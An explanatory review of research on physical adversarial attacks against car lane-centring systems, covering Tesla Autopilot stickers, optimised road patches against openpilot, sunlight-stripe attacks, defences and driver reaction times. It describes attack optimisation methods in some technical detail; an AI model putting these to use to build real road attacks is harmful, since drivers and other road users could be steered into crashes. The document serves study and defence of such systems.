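Unlike most misread signs, a false lane line can directly change how the car steers. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers to steer a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Sato and colleagues knew of no earlier adversarial attack on lane centring in a production car.

### A real line was hard to erase

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed their own pictures to its neural network and read the results. For each camera picture, the network produced a "lane image", in which brighter pixels meant greater confidence that a lane line was there. The software then joined these pixels into lines, discarded likely errors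 and added the remaining lines to a map used for steering.

The researchers could not follow the network's calculations, so they treated it as a black box whose output they could read. They needed to break into the car's computer only to develop the attack. The stickers would also work on a car whose computer nobody had broken into.

The researchers first tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. In edited pictures, heavy noise over the left-hand line removed it from the lane image, but lighter noise had almost no effect. Patches stuck around a real line also made it disappear from the car's display, but the researchers expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to use unobtrusive marks to disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla.

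### Three marks at a crossroads

The researchers then added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a false lane line with high confidence. Next, they put small stickers on the ground at a junction and drove towards it with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring feature, switched on.

The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across the junction, it treated the centre line of the road ahead as its right-hand line, although that line should have been on its left, and so it drove into the oncoming lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the car steered this way based only on the lane lines its cameras detected. The car could have ignored the false line if it had detected that the line led into oncoming traffic.

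### A search for faint marks with a strong effect

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues replaced this trial and error with a systematic search. The team included members of Keen Lab and used the same car model, hardware and software version.

Their marks were plain bright strips, which they described with eight numbers, including length, width, angle and added brightness. Most of these were physical measurements, so the researchers could reproduce a computed mark on the road. For each set of numbers x, a program drew the marks into a camera picture, ran Tesla's network and calculated a score:

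S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)

V_lane measures how strongly the system detects a lane. It is the total brightness of the false line's pixels in the lane image. V_perturb estimates how visible the marks are to people and equals the number of altered pixels multiplied by their added brightness.

Suppose a mark covers 200 pixels and makes each one 10 steps brighter on a 255-step scale. V_perturb is then 2,000, and if V_lane is 600,000, the score is 300. Making the mark 20 steps brighter doubles V_perturb, so the score rises only if V_lane more than doubles. Because the network's confidence has an upper limit, extra brightness eventually lowers the score, so the search favours thin, faint marks.

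Without access to the network's internals, the researchers compared five search methods that need only the score, and particle swarm optimisation worked best. It starts with a group of random candidates, 30 in this case, and changes each one repeatedly by

v_new = w·v + c₁r₁·(p − x) + c₂r₂·(g − x)

Here x is the candidate's current value, v is its previous change, p is the best value it has found and g is the best value any candidate has found. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ and the random numbers r₁ and r₂ determine the weight of each term. For example, a candidate strip might be 10 centimetres wide, with 6 as its own best width and 2 as the group's best. If v is zero and the other two terms each have a weight of 0.5, the width changes by −2 − 4 = −6, to 4 centimetres.

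A simpler method, which shrank a large mark one dimension at a time, took 1,262 trials to reach a score of 369. The swarm reached 450 in 87 trials because it could adjust the dimensions together.

In five pictures that differed in surroundings or lighting, the best scores ranged from 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean ground. The best marks were 1 to 5 centimetres wide and 7 to 28 brightness steps lighter than the ground. In one example, the network detected no line in the original picture but a clear one after the program added a strip that was almost invisible in print.

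V_perturb is only a rough measure of how noticeable the marks are to people. It does not account for the background, so a faint strip gets the same value on smooth tarmac as among stains that would disguise it. The researchers judged by eye that drivers would hardly notice the marks and did not test this with participants.

### The car's response on the road

Jing and colleagues used white stickers in the physical tests because they could not precisely control the added brightness. The stickers probably stood out more than the faint marks in the digitally edited images, so the digital results do not show how noticeable the physical attack was.

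The researchers drove towards the stickers from 15 metres to 3 metres away and recorded 60 lane images on each approach. A single straight sticker could produce a false line over the whole distance, and the attack worked in both bright and dark surroundings. Turning the sticker by 15 or 30 degrees weakened the false line, which suggests it is harder to send a car off at a sharp angle.

In the final test, the car approached a crossroads at an average speed above 40 km/h, with Autosteer on and nobody operating the controls. Just before the junction, it detected the false line and began to swerve. It ended up 5.1 metres off course in the oncoming lane and kept going. This is a vehicle-level success because the attack changed the car's path and not just its display. But neither the 2019 report nor the 2021 paper gives a success rate over repeated crossings, so the tests don't show how reliably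 the attack works.

Jing's group also calculated that the car would move 5.1 metres off course in 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds the group cited for a driver to react to something unexpected. The 0.918-second figure is almost certainly too low. At 40 km/h, a car travels 10.2 metres in that time, exactly twice the sideways distance, so the calculation appears to assume that the car was already heading 30 degrees off course at the start.

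A car travelling straight has to build up sideways speed. To move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, it would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 metres per second squared, still a sharp turn, the same movement would take about 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.3 seconds could start correcting before the car had moved the full distance, but it would already be about 2.5 metres off course and well outside its lane.

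### Why the detector was too sensitive

Jing's group concluded that Tesla's lane detector was too sensitive, rather than too weak, and reported lines on too little evidence. This would explain both 2019 results. If a few traces of paint are enough for the detector to report a line, an attacker has to hide nearly all of a real line to erase it but needs only a few marks to create a false one.

Training could produce this kind of failure. Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines. People labelling these images would mark the whole line, including where the paint had worn away, so the network would learn to fill in long gaps between short traces. This is useful on an old road, where missing the line could make the car drift. But the network may also fill in the gaps between three stickers in a row, because they look much like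 the remains of a worn line.

Neither group saw Tesla's training data, so this cause remains a plausible guess. There is better evidence that the detector was over-sensitive. The three squares used in 2019 did not come from an elaborate search, which suggests that the detector accepted crude marks in general, not only carefully computed patterns. The same weakness could make a car follow leftover road markings by accident.

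The defences that Jing's group proposed, none of which it tested, face the same trade-off. The car could reject lines that are much thinner than real ones or turn too sharply, but a strict test would also reject some worn lines. Adding pictures of false marks to the training data, labelled as not being lines, might teach the network to distinguish them from real lines. The group also suggested checking the car's position with satellite navigation or radar, and warning the driver about abnormal lines.

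### Tesla's replies

According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla called the 2019 lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla also decided that the report did not qualify for its bug bounty program. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reports that the program paid up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla still acknowledged the time, effort and skill behind the work and looked forward to more reports from the group.

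Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was warmer, and The Register's *FYI* (2019) quotes him as saying, "Solid work by Keen, as usual". His praise does not show that he considered the lane attack realistic, because the researchers had also taken control of the steering with a gamepad, through a flaw that Tesla had already fixed.

Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, sided with Tesla, telling FreightWaves that the altered road was "more akin to a booby trap" than a software bug. The comparison is fair in that somebody has to tamper with the road, but an ordinary booby trap would endanger every driver. These stickers were dangerous because the car treated them as a lane line, which a person would not do.

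When Jing's group reported its later results, Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour with Autosteer on. Its defence was that the driver would correct the car in time, and it again stressed that the driver must pay full attention. It mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

### A junction without lane lines

Sato and colleagues objected that the 2019 stickers were placed where there were no lane lines, whereas lane centring is designed for roads that have them. At a junction, the detector has no real line nearby that conflicts with the false one. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how lane centring would behave on a well-marked motorway. Sato's group designed its own road-patch attack for lanes with intact markings.

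But a driver can have the function on at a junction. Autosteer stayed on as the test cars crossed, and Tesla's manual sets a speed rule for using it on residential roads, where junctions are common. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, notes that Tesla describes Autopilot as assistance "within a specified driving environment" under the driver's supervision. If the car doesn't enforce the limits of that environment, drivers have to know them and switch the function off in time. The objection therefore narrows the range of roads on which the attack matters, but it doesn't remove the danger at junctions.

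### Later cars and false lines made of light

Both Keen Lab studies describe software from early 2018. In 2019, The Register could not establish whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane-recognition flaw. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a projected image of lanes to make the autopilot of a Tesla Model X, also with hardware 2.5, veer towards oncoming traffic. No test of false lane lines on later Tesla hardware appears to have been published, so it is not publicly known whether the weakness remains.

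*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes false lines made of sunlight. The light falls through slots in a roadside canopy and forms bright stripes in the canopy's shadow. The researchers chose the shape of the stripes by testing them on three lane detectors, then tried them on openpilot 0.9.5, an open-source driver-assistance system.

In simulation, openpilot detected a single stripe as a lane line but soon returned to the real lines or the kerb. Two parallel stripes, which looked like both edges of a lane, could make the car steer off course, even into an oncoming vehicle.

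The researchers also fitted openpilot to a 2022 Honda Civic, which followed the stripes on a mock road and hit cardboard barriers. But they put the real lines only 1.6 metres apart, too close together for a Civic, which is about 1.8 metres wide. Most traffic lanes are at least 3 metres wide, so the test is weak evidence of what would happen on an ordinary road.

In videos of a simulated drive on a clear day, participants missed the stripes in 80 per cent of trials. They reported nothing unusual in 86 per cent of trials without stripes, so the attack barely increased how often they reported something. The simulated car moved at only about 10 km/h, and the participants were watching a screen instead of driving.

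Tracking lines from frame to frame offered a partial defence. A filter predicted each line's next position and prevented the three detectors from accepting the false line in 58.5 to 68 per cent of cases.

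## Road patches that bend a correctly marked lane

Sato and colleagues designed a dirty-looking road patch to steer cars running openpilot out of their lane. Unlike the Keen Lab stickers, the patch has to work where the lane markings are intact. In tests on recorded drives, it brought the car to the edge of its lane in about 0.9 seconds. The group never drove a car over a full-size patch, so the evidence for the attack comes from several partial tests.

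### Why one fooled frame does almost nothing

Openpilot processes 20 camera frames and sends 100 steering commands each second. In the cars the group modelled, each command can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees. With five commands per frame, misreading one frame can change the angle by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the software outputs 90. At 45 mph (72 km/h), this moves the car sideways by no more than about 0.3 millimetres before the next frame.

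The effect grows quickly if the following frames are wrong too, because each command adds to the angle that the previous ones produced. Suppose the front wheels turn one-fifteenth as far as the steering wheel and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, values that also reproduce the group's 0.3 millimetres. If the steering turns at its maximum rate of 25 degrees a second, the sideways distance y at 45 mph after t seconds is roughly

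y = 0.73 · t³ metres

The car is then 9 centimetres off course after half a second and 73 centimetres after one second. A successful attack therefore has to fool openpilot in nearly every frame for about a second.

Steering limits are supposed to keep a car from changing its path too quickly for the driver to respond safely, as openpilot's *Safety* page requires. But the limits that openpilot takes from international standards still allow the car to move 1 metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. One of these standards, ISO 11270, covers lane-keeping systems. iTeh's summary of it, *Intelligent transport systems*, gives example limits of 3 metres per second squared for sideways acceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which that acceleration increases. A car within both limits could still move 0.735 metres sideways in about a second, enough to reach the line from the middle of an American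 highway lane.

### Predicting what the camera will see

Once the patch makes openpilot steer, the camera films it from a new position and angle. A pattern computed only for the original views might stop working as soon as the car begins to drift.

The search for a pattern takes thousands of rounds, far too many for test drives. A conventional driving simulator would need a detailed 3D model of the road and would slow the search down. Sato's group instead took one ordinary recording of a drive and calculated how each frame would have looked from the drifting car:

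1. The program converts the frame to a bird's-eye view and pastes the patch onto the road.
2. It shifts and rotates this view to match the car's predicted position, then converts it back to the camera's perspective.
3. It crops the image as openpilot would and runs openpilot on it to get a steering angle.
4. It uses that angle to predict where the car will be in the next frame.

The last step uses a motion model M, a set of equations for how a car responds to steering:

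Sₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ, τₜ) + εₜ

Here Sₜ is the car's position, heading and speed in frame t, and τₜ is the steering angle. The small random error εₜ makes the search favour patterns that still work when the car's motion differs slightly from the prediction.

Shifting a photograph by a metre and turning it by 10 degrees leaves gaps at the edges, but Openpilot's lane detector uses only a small central part of the frame, which remains complete.

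### Bending the path instead of the steering angle

It is impractical for the search to aim directly for the largest possible steering angle, because it would have to calculate how each pixel affects that angle. Openpilot's steering controller solves its own optimisation problem for every frame, and no simple formula links its answer to the pixels.

The group therefore targeted the desired path, which is computed one step earlier. If that path bends left, the controller steers left. Openpilot's curve fitting can be written as ordinary algebra, so the search can calculate how each pixel affects the path.

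Let ρₜ′(d) be the slope of the desired path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t. With slopes towards the attacker's chosen side counted as negative, the search makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over frames t of [ sum over distances d of ρₜ′(d) + λ‖Ωₜ‖ ]

A straight path adds nothing to the first part. A path with slopes of −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03 at three points adds their sum, −0.06. As in the 2018 sticker formula, the λ term penalises strong patterns.

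The program calculates changes to the pattern for each frame and averages them, giving more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the image. Otherwise, the early frames, which show the whole patch at a distance, would dominate the result.

### What makes the patch look like dirt

The patch starts as a plain asphalt colour. The search may only lighten it in shades of grey, because dust and stains on a road mostly look whitish. Every added stain must stay darker than the lane lines, and in the main tests at least half of the patch kept its original colour.

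Where the patch covers a real lane line, the group drew the same line on top. This made the attack harder, but a driver can still read the lane correctly, so the patch counts as an adversarial alteration. A patch that erased the line would also give road workers an obvious reason to remove it.

### Results on recorded drives

The group took 40 ten-second clips from drives in a Toyota RAV4 in California, half on highways and half on local roads. It tried to push the car both left and right in each clip, which made 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, it moved the car sideways by at least the distance between the side of a centred car and the lane line, which is (L − C)/2 for a lane of width L and a car of width C. The RAV4 is 2.13 metres wide including its mirrors, so the distance was 0.735 metres in a 3.6-metre highway lane and 0.285 metres in a 2.7-metre local lane.

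The faintest of three patterns succeeded in 97.5 per cent of scenarios and the two stronger ones in all of them. In successful attacks, the car took 0.89 to 0.90 seconds on average to reach the lane line. On a local road, a car that touches the line has drifted less than 30 centimetres.

When the car's path differed from the predicted one by a metre on average, 95 per cent of attacks still succeeded. The rate fell when the car started near either edge of the lane, but stayed at or above 88 per cent.

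The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. The handbook's figure is for braking, and Sato's group assumed that taking back the steering wheel takes as long. The comparison doesn't depend on the 2.5-second limit, because 0.9 seconds is also less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that Jing's group cited for an unexpected event.

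The group tested two simpler attacks over the same area to find out whether such an elaborate pattern was necessary. One used a patch computed from a single frame, with random shifts and rotations in place of the predicted drift. The other used a solid white line. The group tried every combination of start and end points for the line on a 20-centimetre grid and kept the best. The table shows the success rates for different lengths of road.

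| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with predicted drift | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch from a single frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Drawn white line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

Predicting the drift clearly helped, especially for short patches. Short lines barely affected openpilot where real lines were present, which supports the group's objection to drawing conclusions from the Keen Lab junction. But a 36-metre line worked in more than half of the scenarios without a computed texture. Sato and colleagues reply that drivers could guess the effect of a stray line and take over immediately. That is plausible, but their survey of drivers did not include drawn lines.

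### Whether drivers would distrust the patch

The group asked 100 people with driving experience to imagine that a lane-centring system was steering. The participants saw still pictures of the road from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would reach the line, and said whether they would take over in each one. Some pictures showed a plain patch without the pattern.

Fewer than 15 per cent of participants would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the line because of either of the two fainter patterns, about the same as for the plain patch. Even for the strongest pattern, the share stayed below 25 per cent until the patch began to affect the steering. Most participants evidently didn't see a dirty patch as a reason to distrust the car.

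The result applies to people who already trust lane centring, because the study excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road. Participants also answered questions about pictures rather than supervising a moving car. In the workshop paper *WIP* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that online participants may not represent ordinary drivers and that a noisy-looking patch could make drivers more alert. They argue that alertness would help little, because the patch takes effect about a second before the car reaches the line and moving the hands takes 0.75 seconds, leaving only about a quarter of a second to notice the problem.

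### Simulated cars and a real one

The recorded drives didn't show whether a printed patch would work, whether the car would hit anything, or how a real car would respond to the false lane, so the group examined these questions in separate tests.

| Test | Patch | Camera images | Movement of the car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Digital | Real footage, altered by software | Calculated | Reached the line in at least 97.5% of scenarios |
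| Miniature road | Printed at 1:12 scale | Real | None | Openpilot requested a sharp left turn |
| Driving simulator | Digital | Computer graphics | Simulated | Hit a barrier or lorry in every run |
| Toyota Camry | None | Bypassed | Real, at 28 mph | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

For the miniature test, the researchers printed a road and a patch on paper and pointed openpilot's camera at them. Openpilot requested 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the digital calculation predicted. Without the patch, it requested 0.9 degrees to the right. The printed patch also worked from 45 camera positions and in 12 lighting conditions, where the requested angle stayed between 20 and 25 degrees.

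This is good evidence that the pattern still works after it is printed and filmed. But the brightest condition, 1,210 lux, was equivalent to a cloudy midday, and bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger. The researchers also kept the camera still while measuring the steering angle, so they did not test whether the printed patch would keep working as a car drifted across it.

The simulator did include the drift. The car hit a concrete barrier on a highway at 65 mph and an oncoming lorry on a local road at 45 mph. It did so from all 18 starting positions, which were 50 or 100 metres before the patch and spread across the lane. Without the patch, the car stayed within 2 centimetres of its course. However, the simulated patch was 70 metres long, about twice as long as the longest one in the tests on recorded drives, so the collision rate is weak evidence about the smaller patches.

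For the road trials, the researchers installed openpilot in a 2019 Camry and drove it at 28 mph on a little-used dead-end road. They replaced the lane detector's output with wrong output recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car steered into cardboard boxes just outside the lane, hitting them five times with its front and five times with its side. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. In ten runs without the false data, the car didn't touch the boxes.

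The Camry trials show that a real car will follow a false lane quickly enough to hit something beside it, but not that a patch can produce that false lane on a real road. The recording also continued regardless of where the car went. A working camera would have sent new images of the real lines as the car approached them, and Openpilot might then have recovered in some cases.

Sato and colleagues say they did not test the complete attack with a real vehicle, because Openpilot would not engage in their car below 28 mph and they had no access to a private track where they could lay a patch. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* lists their work among digital attacks, which fairly describes its main results.

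### What an attacker would need

The method requires white-box access to the lane-centring software, a recording of the target road from the same kind of car, and knowledge of that car's steering characteristics. For systems other than openpilot, an attacker would first have to buy or rent a car and extract the software, as Keen Lab did with a Tesla.

The group also tested transfer between three openpilot versions with different network designs. On average, a patch made for one version succeeded against a different version 63 per cent of the time. The versions came from the same developer, so this figure probably overstates how well a patch would transfer to another company's system. The group could not test that because no other production system was open source.

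The size of the patch is a bigger obstacle. In the tests on recorded drives, it was 5.4 metres wide, which is 1.8 metres wider than an American highway lane, and 24 to 36 metres long. The largest version covered 194 square metres, about as much as a singles tennis court. Leaving gaps so that the patch covered only about half of this area reduced success to 93.8 per cent and raised the average time to 1.28 seconds. Covering 40 per cent still required 78 square metres of printed surface, and success fell to 76.3 per cent.

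*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* calls the road patch impractical for these reasons. The paper's own attack uses stripes of sunlight, which need no work on the road itself. This judgement supports the paper's case for its own method, but it is hard to dispute for a busy highway. An attacker would have more time on a quiet local road, where the car also has less room before it reaches the line.

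### Which lane detectors resist best

Openpilot's way of finding lanes is only one of several. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, by Sato and his colleague Qi Alfred Chen, compares four types, each represented by a publicly available research model:

- Segmentation (SCNN) decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line.
- Row-wise classification (UltraFast) picks the most likely position of each line in every row of the image.
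- Curve fitting (PolyLaneNet) outputs the coefficients of a smooth curve for each line.
- The anchor-based type (LaneATT) starts with straight candidate lines and adjusts them sideways.

The researchers connected each model to openpilot's steering software and simulated 20 highway drives, attacking once to the left and once to the right in each. The black-box attacks used only the model's output. The table shows how often an attack moved the car at least 0.735 metres in the intended direction. The second column shows how often the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path without an attack.

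| Model | Strayed without an attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Black-box drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

PolyLaneNet did best in every column, although it scored lowest on the standard accuracy test for unaltered images, at 72 per cent. LaneATT scored highest, at 94 per cent, but was the easiest to mislead with a drawn line. The test counts a detected point as wrong if it is more than 20 pixels from the true line. A detected line that runs parallel to the real one can therefore fail and still keep the car straight, while one that curves away slightly can pass and steer the car out of its lane.

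PolyLaneNet's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The model tends to predict straight lines, which suits highways but might cause trouble on a winding road. The search for damaging lines also seems to have often missed PolyLaneNet's weaknesses. Lines computed for PolyLaneNet moved the car far enough in either direction in 48 per cent of scenarios, while lines computed for LaneATT did so in 90 per cent when used against PolyLaneNet.

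White-box patches made for one of the four models also worked on the others in 48 to 95 per cent of scenarios, again counting movement in either direction. All four were trained on the same road images, and a carmaker's model might not be. Three of them also strayed in at least a fifth of the attack-free drives. The researchers attribute part of this to inaccuracies in the simulated motion and unsteady human driving, but the models are still poor stand-ins for a production system.

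Sato and Chen note in *WIP*, a 2022 update, that Tesla's Model S used segmentation and openpilot used curve fitting, the two types of lane detection that best resisted drawn lines. They attribute these choices to careful design by the companies. This explanation is speculative, since both types have other advantages. Curve fitting, for example, needs little computing power. Segmentation also didn't stop the Tesla from following Keen Lab's stickers.

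### Defences and the companies' replies

Sato's group tested five defences that alter the camera image before it reaches the lane detector: JPEG compression, coarser colour values, random noise, blurring, and a network that redraws the image from a compressed version. At settings that did not harm normal driving, 99 to 100 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also disrupted ordinary lane centring. For example, coarser colour values blocked 46 per cent of attacks but made the system fail in 10 per cent of normal drives.

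These filters were designed mainly to remove faint pixel noise, but the patch consists of large, visible stains. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports that four such filters gave similarly limited protection against stripes of sunlight.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* uses the lane detector's own estimate of its uncertainty to limit an attack's effect on steering, because such attacks usually make the detector's output abnormal. Sato's group thought the most feasible protection was a comparison with detailed lane maps, although these are expensive to maintain.

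In August 2020, the group began informing 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems about the attack. By July 2021, ten had replied that they were investigating, and some had met the researchers. The group did not name the companies or report any resulting change to a car. Sato and Chen wrote in their 2022 update that they knew of no production driving system with a defence against adversarial attacks.

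As a simpler measure, the researchers also suggested warning drivers that lane centring may not work properly on roads that are dirty or have patches. They checked the manuals of systems from 11 companies, including Tesla, Honda and Toyota, and none listed this limitation. A warning might lead some drivers to hold the wheel when they see such a patch, though it would not make the steering itself safer.

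### Road-surface tests since 2025

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have driven a car over a full-size patch of this kind. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) again found openpilot highly susceptible to patches, including ones that affect its steering. The openpilot versions that Sato's group attacked date from 2019 or earlier, and newer models that plan a path without explicit lane lines need separate tests.

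The closest recent physical experiment, *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), targeted object detection rather than lane detection. It used printed posters that resemble road surface to make a detector report objects that aren't there. Wrinkling or partly covering a poster usually only shifted the false object. Colour mattered more, and changes in lighting, printing or reflection could spoil the attack. Brightly coloured posters were less affected by such changes but easier to notice. The researchers did not test the posters in rain or darkness, where they expected both kinds to perform poorly.

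A grey patch designed to look like dirt may have the same weakness. Sato's group measured how its camera recorded printed greys and corrected the pattern to compensate, which probably helped in the miniature test. On a real road, sun, rain and tyre marks would keep changing those greys.

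## Whether the driver or another safety system can step in

Tesla responded to the Keen Lab stickers by saying that an attentive driver would correct the car. To do so, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide how to respond, and move a hand or foot far enough to change the car's course. Sato and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds for all of this, but their road patch moved a car to the lane line in about 0.9 seconds. A single reaction time is a poor guide, however, because measured times vary widely with the situation.

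### Noticing an error without a warning

An adversarial alteration gives the car wrong information, so the car usually does not prompt the driver to take over. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls this a silent failure, meaning that the driver gets no alert and has to detect the fault before responding.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested how 48 drivers in a simulator responded to silent failures of a Level 2 system, such as not reacting to a pedestrian. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers did not intervene in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15 per cent. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, with a range of zero to 5.8. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about a second later when the hazard was hidden at first. Ordinary drivers might do worse,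 because these drivers had practised with one silent failure beforehand and three-quarters of them had an extra display showing what the car had detected or planned.

Many cars show on the dashboard whether they detect the lane markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared this display in 13 production models with the confidence of a separate camera system filming the same road and with the driver's steering. They could not see what the car's own camera detected, so they estimated the display's reliability from how often the three signals agreed. By this estimate, the display showed a problem in only 47 per cent of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect.

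A false-lane attack would probably make the display even less useful. Keen Lab's marks made Tesla's network detect a line with high confidence, so such a display would show nothing wrong.

### From noticing to steering

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a test-track experiment in which drivers were briefed on the system's limits and kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car drifted into the next lane, 38 per cent did nothing. More than 30 per cent crashed into a stationary object.

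Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, timed each stage of a steering correction. Their simulator reproduced how a Volkswagen and a Tesla had run wide in tight bends. After almost 9 kilometres without a fault, the simulated car crossed into the oncoming lane as another vehicle approached. All 31 drivers who had the system switched on left their lane. They reported that they did not realise they had to intervene until the car was close to the centre line or crossing it.

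The researchers measured reaction time from when the car reached the centre line. On average, drivers took 0.37 seconds to begin moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, and 0.65 seconds to turn it as far as they were going to, a total of 1.46 seconds. The cars spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane. The paper's range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds for total reaction time reflects uncertainty about the average, and individual drivers varied more.

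When the car reached the line, 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands off the wheel, which the simulated system allowed for 15 seconds at a time. The conditions otherwise favoured a quick response, because the drivers were aged 24 to 46, had nothing to distract them and could see a vehicle coming towards them.

A driver who takes the wheel does not immediately regain normal control. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automatic steering disrupts the usual coordination between a driver's eyes and hands, and drivers in one experiment steered less steadily after taking over.

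### Why one reaction time does not fit every case

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in the studies reviewed by *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with another task. The overall average is close to the 2.5 seconds that Sato's group assumed, but it combines very different situations. Much of this research also measures the time from a takeover request, which drivers don't receive when the system fails silently.

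Recordings from real roads show that a takeover does not end the danger at once. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

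The researchers then calculated the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives four seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

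These recordings include only occasions when a driver took over, so they cannot show how often drivers miss an error. The time-to-collision results also concern approaching another vehicle, not drifting out of a lane.

### Testing the driver, brakes and command limits

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* compares several safeguards in a simulator. A car running openpilot approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six different situations. The researchers did not show the camera a patch. They changed the neural network's output directly, using errors in the range that earlier studies had reported for successful patches:

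- To imitate a patch on the vehicle ahead, they falsified the distance to that vehicle by 10 to 38 metres.
- To imitate a road patch, they changed the curvature of the car's desired path by 3 per cent, which altered the steering angle by up to 10 degrees.
- In a third set of runs, they combined both errors.

Without safeguards, all 360 runs ended in an accident, which the researchers defined as hitting the vehicle ahead, leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. They added a simulated driver, who responded 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible sign of danger, such as the car coming within half a metre of a lane line. They tested emergency braking with the falsified distance and with an independent sensor. They also added a check on the software's commands that limited acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and braking to 3.5, but did not test it on its own. The table shows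 the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Safeguards | False distance | False steering | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Braking with falsified distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Braking with independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with falsified distance | 51% | 47% | 50% |
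| Driver, command limits and braking with independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, but no combination prevented much more than half of those caused by false steering. Each figure comes from about 120 runs, so the differences between 46, 48 and 53 per cent could be due to chance.

The fall from 69 to 38 per cent in the last column is too large for that. The researchers attribute the poorer results of the combined safeguards mainly to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver's actions. Emergency braking cannot be the whole explanation, because among the combinations that included the driver, the one with the lowest result did not use it.

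The simulated driver prevented 77.5 per cent of the steering accidents with a one-second reaction time, compared with 40 per cent at 3.5 seconds. But it always noticed the danger and responded, unlike many of the people in the experiments. The steering error was also probably milder than the one Sato's patch caused, which would have taken the car out of its lane before the slower drivers reacted.

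The attack may not have caused all of the accidents. When the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop, openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs even with no falsified data.

### Why emergency braking misses a drift

Automatic emergency braking responds to an object in the car's path. A car drifting towards an empty lane may have nothing in front of it, so the system has no collision to predict. A barrier or an oncoming vehicle may enter the car's path only after the car has turned towards it, when little time remains. Braking then reduces the speed of the impact but does not steer the car back into its lane.

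In the 2025 simulations, emergency braking prevented about 40 per cent of the steering accidents, but only because there was slower traffic ahead. The car approached the vehicle in front quickly enough to trigger the brakes and stopped before leaving the lane. Emergency braking never activated in the Camry trials by Sato's group.

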